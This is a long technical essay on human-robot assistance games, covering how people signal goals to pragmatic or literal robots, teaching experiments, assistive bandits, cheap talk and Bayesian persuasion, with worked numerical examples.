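The second step justifies a shortcut planners often use: assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the present turn. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is correct in an action-separable game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use it in an algorithm that checks both conditions and lists which moves stand for which goals. Its running time grows with the number of goals multiplied by the number of moves each player has. If a game fails either condition, the algorithm reports this and returns no strategy.

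When there are several equally good ways to do a job, people can plausibly signal their goal without doing the job any worse. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a teacher who wants to show that a blue block should be next to a green one, which already has a red block close to it. Moving the blue block to the green one leaves it near both of the others, so the goal is unclear. Moving the green block to the blue one takes it away from the red one, which makes the goal obvious. In the paper's simulations, a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner, both artificial, learned faster together than a naive pair, especially from few demonstrations.

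People also seem, to some extent, to signal their goal when doing so doesn't make their move less useful. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people rearrange blocks when only one of each pair knew the goal. Among equally useful first moves, the players who knew the goal favoured ones that fitted fewer other goals.

### The human's reason to signal depends on imagined mistakes

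This argument depends on the imagined literal robot sometimes making mistakes. If b is below 1/3 and the literal robot never makes mistakes, it always does the opposite of what the human did. Someone who wants the low shape then gets 0 from either move, and someone who wants the tall shape gets 2 from either. Neither has a reason to prefer one move, so the pragmatic robot can't infer anything from the choice. The same problem arose in the office-supplies game when the robot's prior was between 0.4 and 0.6.

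Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this. They let the human become perfectly rational while the imagined robot still makes occasional mistakes. The result holds even when those mistakes are very rare, because a perfectly rational human acts on any advantage, however small, while a human who isn't perfectly rational may miss it.

The payoffs show how rational she has to be. Suppose again that the prior for the low shape is 0.25, and keep the level-0 human perfectly rational, as they do. The pragmatic robot then needs β to be at least this high before a block at the side persuades it to build the low shape:

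| Imagined robot's rationality (β_R) | Advantage of the top for someone who wants the tall shape | β she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | about 1,640 |

At β_R = 20, she would have to respond reliably to a difference of less than a thousandth of a point in a game worth 2 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the requirement grows exponentially, roughly as e^(β_R κ), where κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b). Imagining a robot that acts almost at random is also a problem, because its replies hardly depend on what she does.

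The β she needs also depends on the robot's prior. The theorem covers the block game for any b above zero, but with β_R = 1 the required β rises from 1.7 at a prior of 0.25 to about 270 at a prior of 0.01. The pragmatic robot can therefore be corrected in principle from any starting belief, but it may be very hard to correct when it is confidently wrong, which is when correction matters most.

When b is above 1/3, this precision is unnecessary. Even a literal robot that never makes mistakes then builds the low shape after a block at the side, so a human who wants the tall shape has a strong reason to use the top. But a pedagogic human then already gets 2 from the literal robot, whichever shape she wants. A pragmatic robot can improve on that only when b is below 1/3, where the human's reason to signal depends on imagined mistakes.

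The mistakes can be hypothetical, because the robot that finally acts is the pragmatic one, which always makes its best reply. The designer can set β_R to whatever value makes the signals clearest. A person is unlikely to calculate the error rate of a robot that doesn't exist, but she might choose the same signals for a simpler reason, which holds even if the robot never makes a mistake. If she wants the tall shape and prefers that the robot be sure of it, she will choose the top, because a block there raises the literal robot's probability for the tall shape to 1, while a block at the side lowers it to 0.6.

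Research on cooperative inference starts from a preference of this kind. The teacher chooses each signal with a probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the truth, the learner updates on that, and the process repeats. With both shapes equally likely, someone who wants the tall shape would use the side 1/2 of the time at first, then 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on towards zero. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) proves that such a process ends in perfect communication if the table of which signals fit which hypotheses is triangular, meaning that its rows and columns can be ordered so that every entry on one side of the diagonal is zero. The block game's table is triangular because the top never fits the low shape. But the theorem is about correct beliefs and ignores any penalty for using a particular signal.

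### When signals cost something

The office-supplies game is not action-separable. A human with θ = 0.52 gives up a little of her own output to signal, so the pair falls just short of the oracle value. Many types also share each of her three actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this kind of sharing "split leverage" and leave it to later work.

The breakfast game fails only the cost condition, because the tea drinker gives up 1 by warming the teapot. Four levels were still enough to reach the best equilibrium there, and also in the office-supplies game with the original prior. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

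The argument also holds approximately if the signals are disjoint but slightly reduce the payoff. If no signal reduces it by more than c, and the human still chooses a different signal for each goal, the pragmatic robot identifies the goal and the pair gets within c of the oracle value. Neither player could then gain more than c by doing something else. A larger reduction might lead her to stop signalling, as the tea drinker would if a full kettle were worth 12 to her.

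The analysis also leaves out moves that make no sense for either shape, such as putting a block far away from the tower. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot seeing such a move would usually lose confidence and choose not to act. A frustrated person might well make such a move, and a robot that stopped in response would at least not build the wrong shape.

### Control over the robot and average payoff

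Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong. This is true in the block game with a prior of 0.25. The literal robot builds the tall shape whatever she does, while the pragmatic robot builds the low shape if she puts her block at the side and the tall shape if she puts it on top. A human who wants the low shape can get it without knowing about signalling, because she would have put her block at the side anyway.

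Someone who wants the tall shape does need to know how the robot will read her move. If she works as if she were alone, she uses the side half the time, and each time she does, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape with complete confidence. With humans like her, the pair's average payoff is 1.25, compared with 1.5 if the robot is literal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when the human is literal, a pragmatic robot can never do better than a literal one. With the payoffs of the block game, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than a third of people signal.

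## Do real people signal to machines, and do they know what to signal?

In the block game, a pragmatic robot beats a literal one on average only if more than a third of people signal. How many would is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from studies of people teaching other people. The teachers change their actions to be informative, but less predictably than the models assume.

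### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move a marker across a grid with three possible goals, and analysed the results of 59. A "Do" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. A "Show" group earned a bonus that depended on a partner, who would watch their moves without knowing which goal was correct.

Suppose one goal lies straight to the right and another lies up and to the right. Someone heading for the upper goal can go right first, which fits both goals, or up first, which doesn't fit the lower one. When routes differed in this way, the Show group took the more informative route 61% of the time and the Do group 35%. The Show group did this even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway. For the third goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups, but the Show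 group took more swerving paths, perhaps to make their final approach look more direct.

The second experiment was closer to an assistance game, because the hidden information was a set of values that would matter again on a different grid. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (worth 0) or dangerous (worth −2), so there were eight possible sets of values. The researchers told all 58 participants in the analysis which colours were safe. They also told participants in the Show group that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

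The Do group took efficient routes, while the Show group made detours to step on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were just as safe, and walked back and forth between colours. The Show group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, and the Do group 0.10 times. Both groups won about the same number of points on their own grids, so the Show group gave up little except time by teaching. The experiment couldn't measure how much people would give up to inform someone.

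*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) made teaching riskier. Players moved on a grid where green tiles sometimes made them jump over the next square, 75% of the time if the tiles were "strong" and 25% if they were "weak". They lost 10 points for landing on a red square. All 80 participants knew which type the green tiles were. The 41 in the Show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner watching them could tell the type.

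A player who tries to jump over a red square from a strong tile lands on it a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5 points. From a weak tile, the expected loss is 7.5 points. A partner who understands this can take the attempt as a sign that the tile is strong, even if the jump fails. A correct answer earns the player 100 points more than a wrong one, so an attempt from a strong tile breaks even if it makes a correct answer 2.5 percentage points more likely.

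The Show group jumped more often, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high as in the Do group. People in the Show group seem to have expected their partners to think about why they jumped. If they had expected their partners just to count successful jumps, they would have had no reason to take these extra risks.

### How much the learner gains

Teaching can help even a literal learner, one that doesn't assume anyone is teaching it. Ho and his co-authors gave the coloured-tile paths from 2016 to a literal learner, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true values better from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's.

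The 2020 paper compares the benefit of teaching with the benefit of expecting to be taught. New participants watched the coloured-tile paths and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told only some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching someone from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 50%, while knowing that the demonstrator was communicating raised them by only 14%. In the jumping experiment, with 320 observers, a Show demonstration more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers about the demonstrator's intentions made no measurable difference.

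In theory, expecting to be taught should help observers who are being taught and mislead those who aren't. Neither experiment found this pattern. Observers may have guessed for themselves who was teaching, or they may have read only a little extra meaning into the paths.

Children can make more use of such information when the cue is obvious. Ho and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with them if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had put the block down without comment or seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds showed no such difference. A phrase like this takes almost no effort to say and makes it clear that the action is meant as a message.

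### When the robot assumes the wrong kind of human

Without such a cue, a robot's designer has to guess whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan compare the four possible combinations. Write H₀ for a literal human, who ignores what the robot learns, and H₁ for a pedagogic one. Write R₀ for a literal robot and R₁ for a pragmatic one. In any game with a shared payoff U,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

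Each inequality follows from a definition:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.
- H₁ is a human who has improved on H₀'s behaviour given that the robot is R₀, so she does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does.

The pedagogic human doesn't have to be perfectly rational, because the proof only requires that she do no worse than before. In the block game with a prior of 0.25 for the low shape, the four payoffs are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.25.

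Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. It is safer in the worst case, but in this game the designer loses more by wrongly choosing the literal robot (0.5) than by wrongly choosing the pragmatic one (0.25). A designer who cares about average performance needs to know how many people teach and how closely their teaching matches the robot's model.

To find out, Milli and Dragan used the paths from the 2016 coloured-tile experiment. Two simulated robots watched each path and guessed which of the eight lists of values was true. The literal robot assumed that people were trying to earn points and sometimes made mistakes. The pragmatic robot used a model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In this model, a teacher acts as if each step earned her

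r + κ(b′ − b).

Here r is the number of points she actually gets, b and b′ are the probabilities a literal robot assigns to the true list before and after the step, and κ is how much she cares about teaching.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with the Do group than the literal robot did with the Show group. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the Show group, who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in ways that affected the robots' performance.

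Not everyone in the Show group behaved like a teacher. The literal model better described 89.7% of the Do group, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of the Show group. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to "unknown unknowns". The swerving paths in Ho's first experiment are an example of teaching that a reasonable model failed to predict.

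### Better predictions, worse guesses

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's estimates of the values with a model in which each person mixes ordinary steps with teaching steps. This model predicted the Show group's paths far better than either original model, but it did not make those estimates any more accurate.

They give a small numerical example of how this can happen, restated here with the breakfast game. Suppose nine people make breakfast. Of the three who want coffee, two grind beans and one fills the kettle. Of the six who want tea, four warm the teapot and two fill the kettle. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for the coffee drinkers but reverses them for the tea drinkers, predicting that two-thirds fill the kettle.

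Model A predicts the actions better. It assigns four times as much probability as model B to what these nine people did. Suppose the robot initially considers coffee and tea equally likely, then sees someone fill the kettle. Its probability for tea becomes 1/2 under model A and 2/3 under model B. Two of the three people who filled the kettle wanted tea, so the robot does better with model B, even though model B predicts the actions less well.

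Model B does better here because its error cancels an error in the prior, which should have been 2/3 for tea. That can't explain the tile experiment, where each participant demonstrated all eight lists, so an even prior was correct. The mixed model may instead have improved at predicting details of people's paths that had little to do with which colours were safe. A robot needs a model that accurately predicts how people with different values behave differently, and a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that.

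### Accuracy or control?

These results are compatible with Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's claim that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong, because the two papers measure different things. Milli and Dragan count correct guesses after a demonstration has ended, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether the human has any action that will get her what she wants.

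On the coloured tiles, people could choose from many paths and the robot began with an even prior, so they could probably lead even a literal robot to the right answer. In the block game, a human who wants the low shape can't lead a literal robot to it if the robot's prior for that shape is below 1/3. The case for pragmatic interpretation is therefore strongest when no move would work with a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, so we don't yet know whether real people would get more of what they want from a pragmatic robot.

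Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach. A simple robot might do better than a sophisticated one if people find it easier to predict how it will interpret them.

### People who train their recommender

Many people already have practice with simple learners of this kind, the programs that choose their music and videos. These programs commonly treat a "like" as evidence about the song or video alone, and so resemble literal robots. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to study whether users adapt to this. They varied what participants knew about the algorithm and the incentives they had to influence what it would play later.

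In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life. Some said they ignore things they like so that they won't get too much of the same. The human in the office-supplies game does something similar when she slightly prefers paperclips but makes one of each.

Suppose a listener skips a novelty song she enjoys because she doesn't want more like it. If the recommender infers that she dislikes the song, it is wrong about her taste but still gives her roughly the music she wants. The mistake would matter more if the company used the same data to recommend concerts. Treating every skip as strategic would be no better, because many people skip songs they dislike.

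This is the most direct evidence that people signal to machines as well as to each other, although the "nearly half" figure is self-reported. A recommender also isn't quite an assistance robot, since the company that runs it may want more of the user's attention than she wants to give. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) cites several other studies of such users, including *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata.

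### When she is still finding out what she likes

So far, the human has known what she wants. But someone who has never heard jazz can't signal whether she would like it, however well she understands the recommender.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. (The name comes from slot machines.) In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

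1. The human asks for an option, based on what she has tried and how much she liked it.
2. The robot sees her request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human finds out how much she likes that option. The robot doesn't.

Say the options are blends of coffee. A robot could serve the blend she has asked for most often. This works if she knows her own taste and only occasionally asks for the wrong blend, but it can fail permanently if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she finds a familiar blend acceptable and would usually love a new one. Her first cup of the new blend happens to be bad, so she asks for the familiar one. Once the robot settles on serving that, she never tastes the new blend again and has no reason to change her request. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases she and the robot have a positive chance of getting stuck like this.

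A robot that knows she is learning can avoid the trap by serving blends she hasn't asked for, at longer and longer intervals, so that she keeps learning about all of them. As long as she asks most often for the blend with the best record, the robot eventually serves her favourite almost every time.

### Why a worse learner can be a better partner

Suppose she follows win-stay-lose-shift. If she enjoyed the last cup, she asks for the same blend again, and if she didn't, she asks for a different one at random. This rule works badly when she is alone, because she abandons even her favourite after one bad cup. If there are four blends, and she enjoys her favourite 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, then in the long run 37.5% of her cups won't be her favourite.

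The same rule works very well with a robot. The robot knows which blend it served last, and she asks for that blend again if she enjoyed it and for something else if she didn't. The robot can work out the result of every cup this way, so it can use her requests as data instead of carrying them out. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as the best possible single player who sees every reward.

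Now suppose she always asks for the blend with the best record. If she has enjoyed nine out of ten cups of one blend and the next is bad, she will probably ask for that blend again, and the robot can't tell that the last cup was bad. The robot learns her conclusion but not the evidence behind it, so it can't use that evidence to reach a better conclusion.

A fairly good learner whose requests hide what she has experienced can make a worse partner for the robot than a poor learner whose requests reveal it. This doesn't apply to someone who would choose perfectly by herself, because the robot could copy her requests.

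Chan and colleagues tested this with five simulated humans, four options and 50 rounds, and trained a neural network to act as the robot. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the human acting alone.

| How the simulated human chooses | Robot expects this strategy | Robot expects her to know her taste already |
|---|---|---|
| Option with the best record, but at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
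| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy alone (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from a robot's help. With that help, its regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human acting alone. That human did slightly worse with a robot because the training method found only an approximately optimal policy. A robot that assumed the human already knew what she liked made results worse in four of the five cases.

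Across the strategies tested, regret with a robot was lower when the human's first five requests carried more information about the best option (r = −0.82). Humans who used less random strategies were generally easier to help.

Real people may not follow any of these strategies, and a robot trained for the wrong one can do harm. For example, the robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift lowered the reward of the human who usually asked for the option with the best record. The robot trained for that human was a better default because it helped all four imperfect learners.

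Win-stay-lose-shift also works best when the robot can overrule the human's requests. Chan and colleagues tried a version in which the human and the robot take turns choosing, so the human gets whatever she asks for on her own turns. If she asks for a random blend to signal that the last cup was bad, she has to drink it, which makes the rule less attractive.

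## What can the human gain by designing her signals in advance?

So far the human has chosen each signal after learning what she wants. She could instead choose a rule beforehand and tell it to the robot, for example that a cup left by the kettle always means she wants coffee. Her benefit depends on how many signals she can send and whether the robot shares her aims.

### Free messages and shared aims

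Suppose the human and the robot share a payoff, and the human can send any message without directly reducing it. Her best rule is then full disclosure, which means telling the robot θ exactly.

To see why, write μ for the robot's belief and W(μ) for what its best reply is worth under that belief:

W(μ) = max over r of Σ μ(θ) u(r; θ).

In the breakfast game, if the robot assigns probability p to coffee, brewing coffee is worth 10p and brewing tea is worth 10(1 − p). W is the larger of the two, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2. In general, the value of each reply is a straight line or flat surface when plotted against the robot's beliefs. W is convex because it equals the highest of these values at each belief.

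A signal splits the prior into several possible posteriors. By Bayes' rule, these must average out to the prior, once each is weighted by how often it occurs. Splitting a belief in this way can never lower the average of a convex function, and the most thorough split leaves the robot certain of θ. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the general result: full disclosure is optimal whenever the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief. (The argument assumes that the robot makes the best reply to what it learns. Honesty can be a mistake with a robot that doesn't.)

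A free message would add little to the average payoff in either running example. A tea drinker who could leave a note would fill the kettle instead of warming the teapot, which would raise the average payoff from 11.7 to 12. In the office-supplies game with the original prior, a note would raise it by only about 0.006.

The note can describe θ coarsely. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, because she can replace each signal with a recommendation to take the action it would have led to. The office-supplies robot has three useful replies, so "paperclips", "staples" and "some of each" are enough. The exact value of θ would help only if the robot later used it for a job with finer choices.

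Commitment helps the players reach the best joint plan, but it can't raise the best achievable payoff here because that plan is already an equilibrium. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender's choice of rule fixes what each message means, which rules out babbling and similar coordination failures. For example, when the office-supplies robot knows that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, a human who announces the natural code in advance avoids the worse equilibrium where alternating best responses get stuck. The robot has to hear and believe her announcement, though she doesn't need to be bound by it.

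### Fewer words than wishes

When the human has only a few signals, she has to decide which wishes will share one. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, study this choice for a salesman who passes customers' problems to an engineer. The two can learn only K words between them. A code sorts all the possible problems into K groups, one for each word, and after hearing a word the engineer has to work out which problem in the group the customer has. If word k covers n_k problems and comes up with probability p_k, the average cost of this work is

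D = Σ p_k d(n_k),

where d increases with the number of problems the word covers.

Suppose a human wants coffee 60% of the time, black tea 20% and green tea 20%, and has only two words to ask with. The robot spends one unit of effort on each drink that her word could mean. If one word means coffee and the other means either tea, the robot's average effort is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 units. If coffee shares a word with green tea, the average rises to 1.8. Crémer and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal code uses broad words for rare events and precise words for common ones. A well-chosen code saves more effort when her wishes are more predictable.

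When two groups use different codes, the misunderstanding can be fatal. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army pilots did not, so the Army pilots didn't think they were breaking the no-fly zone's rules, and the fighter pilots didn't expect to find them there. This was one of several mismatches between the two services' codes.

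Signals can also be costly because they take effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) study signals whose cost is proportional to the uncertainty they remove, which can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the original breakfast game, the chance of coffee is 0.7. If each bit costs the human 5 in effort, telling the robot exactly which drink she wants would remove 0.88 bits and cost 4.4, but it would raise the value of the drink by only 3, from 7 to 10. Her best rule is a rough hint that leaves the robot 80% sure of one drink or the other, which costs about 0.8 and raises the value of the drink to 8. If a bit cost more than about 8.2, she would do best to say nothing.

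### Dividing up a space of meanings

The engineer in Crémer's model always finds the right problem eventually, so when choosing which problems should share a word, only how common they are matters. A robot that has to act at once will often get the human's wish slightly wrong, so it helps if wishes that share a word are similar.

Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) analyse this case in *Voronoi Languages*, assuming that the players have the same interests and that there are infinitely many possible meanings but a limited number of words. In the equilibria they characterise, the robot interprets each word as a kind of average of the meanings it covers, and the human uses the word whose interpretation is closest to what she wants. The words therefore divide the space of meanings into regions without holes or dents, known as Voronoi cells.

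If θ is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely and the loss is the squared error, three words divide the scale into equal thirds. The average loss is then 1/108, compared with 1/12 if she says nothing. With two dimensions, there can be good and bad ways to divide the space. Suppose she may want any temperature on a scale from 0 to 2 and any brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and she has two words:

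| What the two words mean | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Warm or cool | 0.17 |
| Bright or dim | 0.35 |
| No words | 0.42 |

Both languages are equilibria. If the robot responds to "bright" and "dim", she can't tell it about temperature by using those words differently, and it can't learn about temperature by interpreting them differently. Jäger and colleagues give examples of inefficient languages that are stable even when players adjust gradually. Choosing the language in advance is most useful in such cases, because players who improve their language step by step may never find the better one.

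The best language also depends on noise and on the context the robot can see. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* extends the model to words that a listener may confuse. It finds that the sender should use very different words for meanings that would be harmful to confuse, and may use words for average meanings less often to stress the extremes. Context, by contrast, lets the sender use one word for two meanings. A cup on the counter could mean coffee in the morning and herbal tea at night. O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, discusses an earlier result that ambiguous signals can beat precise ones when signals are costly and receivers can see such contextual cues, and shows that ambiguity can also help without those cues.

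### A robot that wants something slightly different

Now suppose the robot's aims differ from the human's. She wants her home heated to a level θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manufacturer has built the robot to save energy, so it prefers θ − b. If the robot sets the heating to r, her loss is (r − θ)² and the robot's is (r − θ + b)². Sending a message adds nothing to either loss.

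Full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. If the robot believed whatever number she gave, it would set the heating b below that number, so she would ask for θ + b to get θ. The robot would then allow for the exaggeration, and she would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, she can tell the robot only which range θ falls in.

To find the ranges, call their endpoints a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. If the robot learns only that θ is between two neighbouring endpoints, it chooses their midpoint minus b. A human at the cutoff a_i must be indifferent between naming the range below and the range above, so a_i lies halfway between the robot's two replies:

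a_i = ½ [(a_{i−1} + a_i)/2 + (a_i + a_{i+1})/2] − b.

Rearranging gives

a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width x, the widths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

At b = 0.05, at most three ranges are possible, and their cutoffs are 0.133 and 0.467. The robot responds to the three messages with heating levels of about 0.02, 0.25 and 0.68. Requests for little heat are the most precise because the human has the least reason to make them falsely. At b = 0.01 there can be seven ranges, and once b reaches 0.25 she can't communicate anything.

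Equilibria with fewer ranges also exist. Crawford and Sobel show that, under conditions this example meets, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they compare the equilibria before the human learns θ.

### The gain from committing to honesty

If the human could commit to a rule, she would choose full disclosure whatever the value of b. When the robot has belief μ, it sets the heating to its mean for θ minus b, and her expected loss is

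Var(θ) + b²,

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ under μ. No signal can change the second term, and full disclosure reduces the first to zero.

| Arrangement at b = 0.05 | Human's average loss | Robot's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0858 | 0.0833 |
| Free messages, no commitment, three ranges | 0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| She commits to reporting θ exactly | 0.0025 | 0 |
| The robot commits to doing what she asks | 0 | 0.0025 |

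The human is worse off when she can exaggerate, because the robot expects her to. Committing to honesty reduces her loss by 86%, even though she would like to break that commitment every time she asks for heat.

The last row shows that the robot can also solve the problem, by giving up its own preference and setting the heating to whatever level she asks for. She then has no reason to exaggerate, and the robot's loss falls from 0.0159 to 0.0025, so obeying her is better even by the robot's own standard.

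A constant difference like b doesn't stop a committed sender from being honest, but some other differences do. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, ω. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme policy and α measures how much the lobbyist's preferred policy depends on the facts. The lobbyist should reveal everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below, however extreme ω* is. This suggests that the distance between a human's and a robot's preferences matters less than whether their preferred actions move in roughly the same direction when θ changes.

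### Revealing part of the truth

Sometimes the best rule mixes truth with deliberate vagueness. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that has two possible results:

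- If the defendant is guilty, it always points to guilt.
- If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7.

The investigation then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and understands why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did.

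The method works for other problems too. It starts with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. In this example, the payoff is 0 when the belief is below a probability of 0.5, and 1 from 0.5 upward. The next step is to draw the lowest concave curve that never goes below this graph. Here, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is 0.6, which is the highest expected payoff any signal can achieve. The best signal produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping section, 0 and 0.5.

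The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, just as she would by acquitting everyone. A robot in her position would gain nothing either. For example, suppose an office robot delivers a parcel first only if it is at least 50% likely to be urgent, and a worker always wants her parcels to go first. If 30% of her parcels are urgent, committing to the same rule gets 60% of all her parcels priority. Without commitment, she would mark every parcel urgent, the robot would ignore the label, and none would get priority.

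The rule is also fragile, because it leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions. If the judge's prior were 0.29 instead of 0.3, a result pointing to guilt would raise her probability of guilt only to about 0.488, and she would never convict. A prosecutor who knew her prior could adjust the investigation and still get a conviction 58% of the time. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast. Its senders can also choose a framing, such as an advertising slogan, that shifts the receiver's prior. A tiny change in the prior can make the sender's payoff jump if the signalling rule is fixed, but the payoff changes smoothly if the sender chooses the best rule for each prior. The paper uses language models to predict how a slogan will change people's beliefs, so small errors in the estimated prior are likely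 in practice.

An AI system can also be the sender, with the human as the receiver. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much a human can learn from a system whose objective is to steer her guesses.

### When could she commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several situations in which commitment is realistic. The law may require disclosure, as it does for prosecutors in the United States. An institution may fix how much it reveals, like a school that gives only coarse grades. Contracts or concern for reputation can bind organisations. Researchers can register a clinical trial before it starts, and a company can let the receiver watch the test, as in a free software trial.

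In most of these cases, somebody can check the result or the procedure. A human's preferences are harder to check, because nobody else can see, for example, how warm she wants her house to be. She can't easily prove that she followed her own rule, so promising to be honest won't help her much with a robot that has different aims.

She could commit by having a device report for her. Suppose a thermostat records how she sets the heating when the robot isn't involved, and sends the robot a summary that she can't edit. She chooses in advance how detailed the summary will be, much as the school chooses its grades. This works only if she doesn't start adjusting the thermostat to influence the summary. Reputation could also commit her if she and the robot interact for a long time and the robot can eventually tell whether her requests were honest.

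Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can never gain more from communicating without commitment than with it, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the human's gain even when she cannot commit.

### Several people and one robot

A robot with no aims of its own may still act on a goal that none of the people it serves shares. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that learns from several humans and then acts for all of them, for instance by maximising the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about her own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

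Suppose Ann and Ben share whatever the office-supplies robot makes, and each gets the full value of the pile. Ann's θ is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2. The robot asks each for their θ and believes the answers. If both are honest, the average is 0.4 and the robot makes 90 staples, worth 36 to Ann and 72 to Ben. If Ann says 1 instead, the average rises to 0.6, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and she gets 54. Ben can respond by saying 0, which brings the average to 0.5. The robot then makes 50 of each, and neither can gain by changing their answer. Their total payoff is 100, compared with 108 if both had been honest.

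Changing the rule for combining the answers won't generally fix this. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's theorem from voting theory to rules under which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people's own demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, every such rule that doesn't use randomness either lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

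Another test used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the 2016 grid-world experiment, on a small simulated map with two humans. The robot pooled both demonstrations, and a program searched for the demonstration that would serve the second human best. An honest demonstration was best when the first human valued something the second also liked, but the second did better by distorting hers when the first valued something she didn't care about. These two cases show that exaggeration can help, but not how often.

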